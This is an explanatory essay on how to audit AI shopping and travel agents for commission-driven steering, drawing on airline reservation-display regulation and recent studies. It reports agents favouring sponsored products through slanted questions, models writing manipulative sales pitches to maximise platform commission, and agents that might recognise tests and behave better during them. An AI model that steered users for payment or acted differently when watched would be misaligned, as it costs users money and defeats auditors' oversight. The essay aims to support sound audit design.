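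A catalogue that included only paying sellers would also bring the bias back, however fair the ranking.

Slanted questions are harder to spot. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* simulated 40 shopping cases in which one model asked questions and another recommended a product. The recommending model chose the sponsored product 40 percent of the time after neutral questions, and 70 percent of the time when the questioning model was told to bring up the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's.

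The slanted questions left 12 shoppers worse off and none better off. But telling the questioning model only that the platform benefited from one of the products changed no recommendations. This suggests that operators don't have to worry much about a model acting on a mild hint, at least in this simple setting, and that deliberately slanting the questions can work very well.

Researchers have also proposed selling influence inside the model. *AdSteer* (2026) describes adjusting the probabilities of the next words as the model writes, so that advertising becomes part of the answer. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) identifies parts of a model's internal activity that affect how readily it recommends particular brands, and proposes letting advertisers bid to change them. If a company used either method, an inspector could read the prompt and all the ranking data and find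 no trace of payment.

### The rules against biased flight displays

US regulators dealt with a similar problem in the 1980s. Travel agents looked up flights on computer terminals supplied by airlines, which used the displays to promote their own flights. American Airlines' system served 43 percent of travel agencies by revenue and United's served 27 percent, according to the Seventh Circuit's 1985 decision in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.*

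One method was to add a hidden penalty of, say, 30 minutes to a competitor's flight. If a customer wanted to leave around noon, a competitor's 12:00 flight would then rank below the owner's 12:25 flight. The screen still showed the true departure times, but it fit only eight flights, and a busy travel agent might not look at the next screen. The court noted that such small advantages apparently brought the airlines millions of dollars in extra revenue.

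In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board banned airlines that owned these systems from biasing the displays, with an exception for certain foreign airlines. The court upheld the rules the following year.

The bias later returned in a less obvious form. Apollo, a system that United and several other airlines owned, began using a ranking that favored connecting flights over one-stop flights. This helped large airlines with hub airports, such as United, and hurt smaller ones. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004), Apollo could list an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to Burbank well below connecting flights that left up to an hour earlier and arrived later. Alaska estimated that the display would cost it $15 million a year. The department responded with two more rules in *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations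 Systems (CRSs)* (1997).

The US Department of Transportation let its ban on biased displays in airline reservation systems expire in July 2004. By then, US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems and were selling more tickets on their own websites. The department still expected some system operators to sell airlines better display positions, partly because those operators had argued for the right to do so.

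A weaker rule has applied since 2016. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016) requires flight search tools to give the most prominent place to flights that best match the user's criteria. They may favor an airline only if they display a notice of this at the top of every page of results. The rule could plausibly cover an AI agent that compares airlines, but it doesn't require airlines to give the agent access to their flights.

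Apollo's display shows why a ranking system's results need checking as well as its inputs. Anyone who compared the flights at the top of the screen with those further down could see that travelers were getting worse options, but an inspector who looked only for airline names in the formula could have missed the bias.

### Turning the own-home comparison into an audit

The main weakness of the own-home studies is that agents' homes may differ from their clients' homes in ways the data don't show. A paired test of an AI agent avoids this, because only the commission changes. It would have five steps:

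1. Collect a wide range of realistic requests, including some where the best advice is to buy nothing.
2. For each request, build a catalogue with several suitable products and fix their prices, descriptions and positions on the page.
3. Choose at random which sellers pay and how much, then run the request again with the commissions switched or removed.
4. Start each run in a fresh session, and save the agent's questions, the products it considered and its full answer.
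5. Compare the results, and repeat the test whenever the operator changes the model, its instructions or its training.

The auditors should include products that are nearly tied, because a small bias affects those choices first. The best product should also sometimes come from a paying seller. *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of agents on shopping sites that try to steer them, keeps the catalogue identical and randomly selects which products the site favors, always excluding the best one for the user. This is a good way to study how agents handle a conflict, but an agent that avoided every paying seller would do well on such a test and still fail users whenever a paying seller had the best offer.

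Choice share is how often the agent picks a product, measured with and without a commission from the seller. If the commission raises the share from 50 to 55 percent, it changes one choice in twenty. Extra cost is the average increase in what users pay for equally good products. If the product that carries the commission costs $20 more than the alternative, users pay an average of $1 more per purchase, or $1 million over a million purchases.

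Auditors should also count how often the agent fails to show the best suitable product. An agent can have the same choice share in both versions and still hide more competitors when a seller pays. Choices among the remaining products might then be reasonable even though users never saw a better one.

### How many trials an audit needs

An agent doesn't always give the same answer to the same request, so a few runs can't reliably reveal a small bias. If p₁ is the choice share without the commission and p₂ is the share with it, the number of trials needed in each version (or arm) is roughly

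trials per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift of that size (80 percent power). Smaller shifts need many more trials:

| Shift in choice share | Trials per arm |
|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | about 90 |
| 50% to 60% | about 380 |
| 50% to 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% to 52% | about 9,800 |
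| 50% to 51% | about 39,200 |

Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials per combination, enough to detect differences of about 20 percentage points. That was adequate for their flight-booking test because many of the effects were very large. An audit of a company that tries to keep its bias small would need far more trials. Detecting a five-point shift would take 3,120 runs, which would cost $312 at 10 cents each.

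The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Running one dishwasher request 1,560 times would give a precise answer about that request but very little information about laptops or flights. Auditors should spread the trials over many requests, and will need more trials if repeated runs of the same request tend to agree.

Matching runs in pairs can reduce the number needed, because the auditor can look only at pairs where the choice changed. Liu tried this with a simulated travel agent. One model, told to maximize the platform's commission, wrote sales messages for holiday packages. A second model, playing the traveler, read the message and a plain statement of the price, commission and extras. A fixed formula then converted its reactions into a decision to accept or reject the package.

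Across 143 pairs, the sales message turned 12 rejections into acceptances and one acceptance into a rejection, a net increase of 7.7 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 0.3 percent of the time. When another model played the traveler, five decisions changed, all in the platform's favor. That result was not statistically significant, because five coin tosses come up all heads or all tails 6.25 percent of the time. With 270 pairs, eight decisions changed in the same direction, and the result was significant.

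TourMart compares a sales pitch with a bare list of facts, so some of the effect may come from lively writing rather than the commission. An audit of a real agent should compare two messages from the same system, written under different commissions. TourMart also tested only cases where the traveler was close to a decision, and didn't test whether the commission affected which package the agent recommended. The 7.7-point result therefore demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how much real travel sites steer people.

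### What switching the commission can miss

If a model learned in training to favor brand A, it will still favor A when A's commission is temporarily switched off, so the test will show no effect. To detect this preference, auditors could swap the brand names on otherwise identical products, or compare the model's choices before and after the operator trained it on sales data. Neither test is conclusive, because a brand can deserve its reputation and training can change a model for many reasons.

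A test also has to start from what the user actually wants. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* describes two people shopping for headphones. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, and both choose comfort. One of them cares even more about a third feature, which the assistant never mentions. The two conversations look the same and end with the same recommendation, which is right for only one shopper. An auditor who reads real conversations can't tell which shopper that is, so the auditor needs to use test shoppers and set their preferences in advance.

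### Access and test recognition

A full audit would require the operator to provide a copy of the system in which the auditor could set each seller's payment. The copy would need to include the search tools, memory and ranking system that real users get, because a test of the language model alone could miss a bias in those other parts.

An operator could also make its agent behave better during tests. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A shopping agent could try to spot tests by looking for new accounts with no purchase history, or for the same unusual request arriving hundreds of times. Language models can sometimes recognize a test without being programmed to, and may then behave differently.

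Realistic accounts and varied requests would make tests harder to recognize, but using real purchases would be better. An auditor could randomly select a small share of purchases on which the operator would give up its commission, then compare the results with the rest. The agent would have no test to detect, and users would lose nothing. This would still miss preferences the model learned in training, so auditors would also need the brand-name test.

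### Who runs the audit

Operators have the best access and could test every update before release, but they have an interest in passing. An outside auditor hired by the operator has a conflict much like that of a buyer's agent paid by the seller, since a strict auditor may lose the next contract. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditor and charging the operator a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

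Barry and colleagues argue that regulators of human agents should look for patterns across a whole brokerage, which are much stronger evidence of steering than one agent's failure to send a client one house. Each test of an AI agent adds evidence about whether such a pattern exists.

Consumer groups could run cheaper tests from the outside and ask a regulator for a full audit when an agent often misses better offers. They would need to publish their prompts, code and raw results so that an operator accused of bias could check for grading mistakes. When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight-booking experiment, small mistakes in how they graded the answers changed some results enormously.
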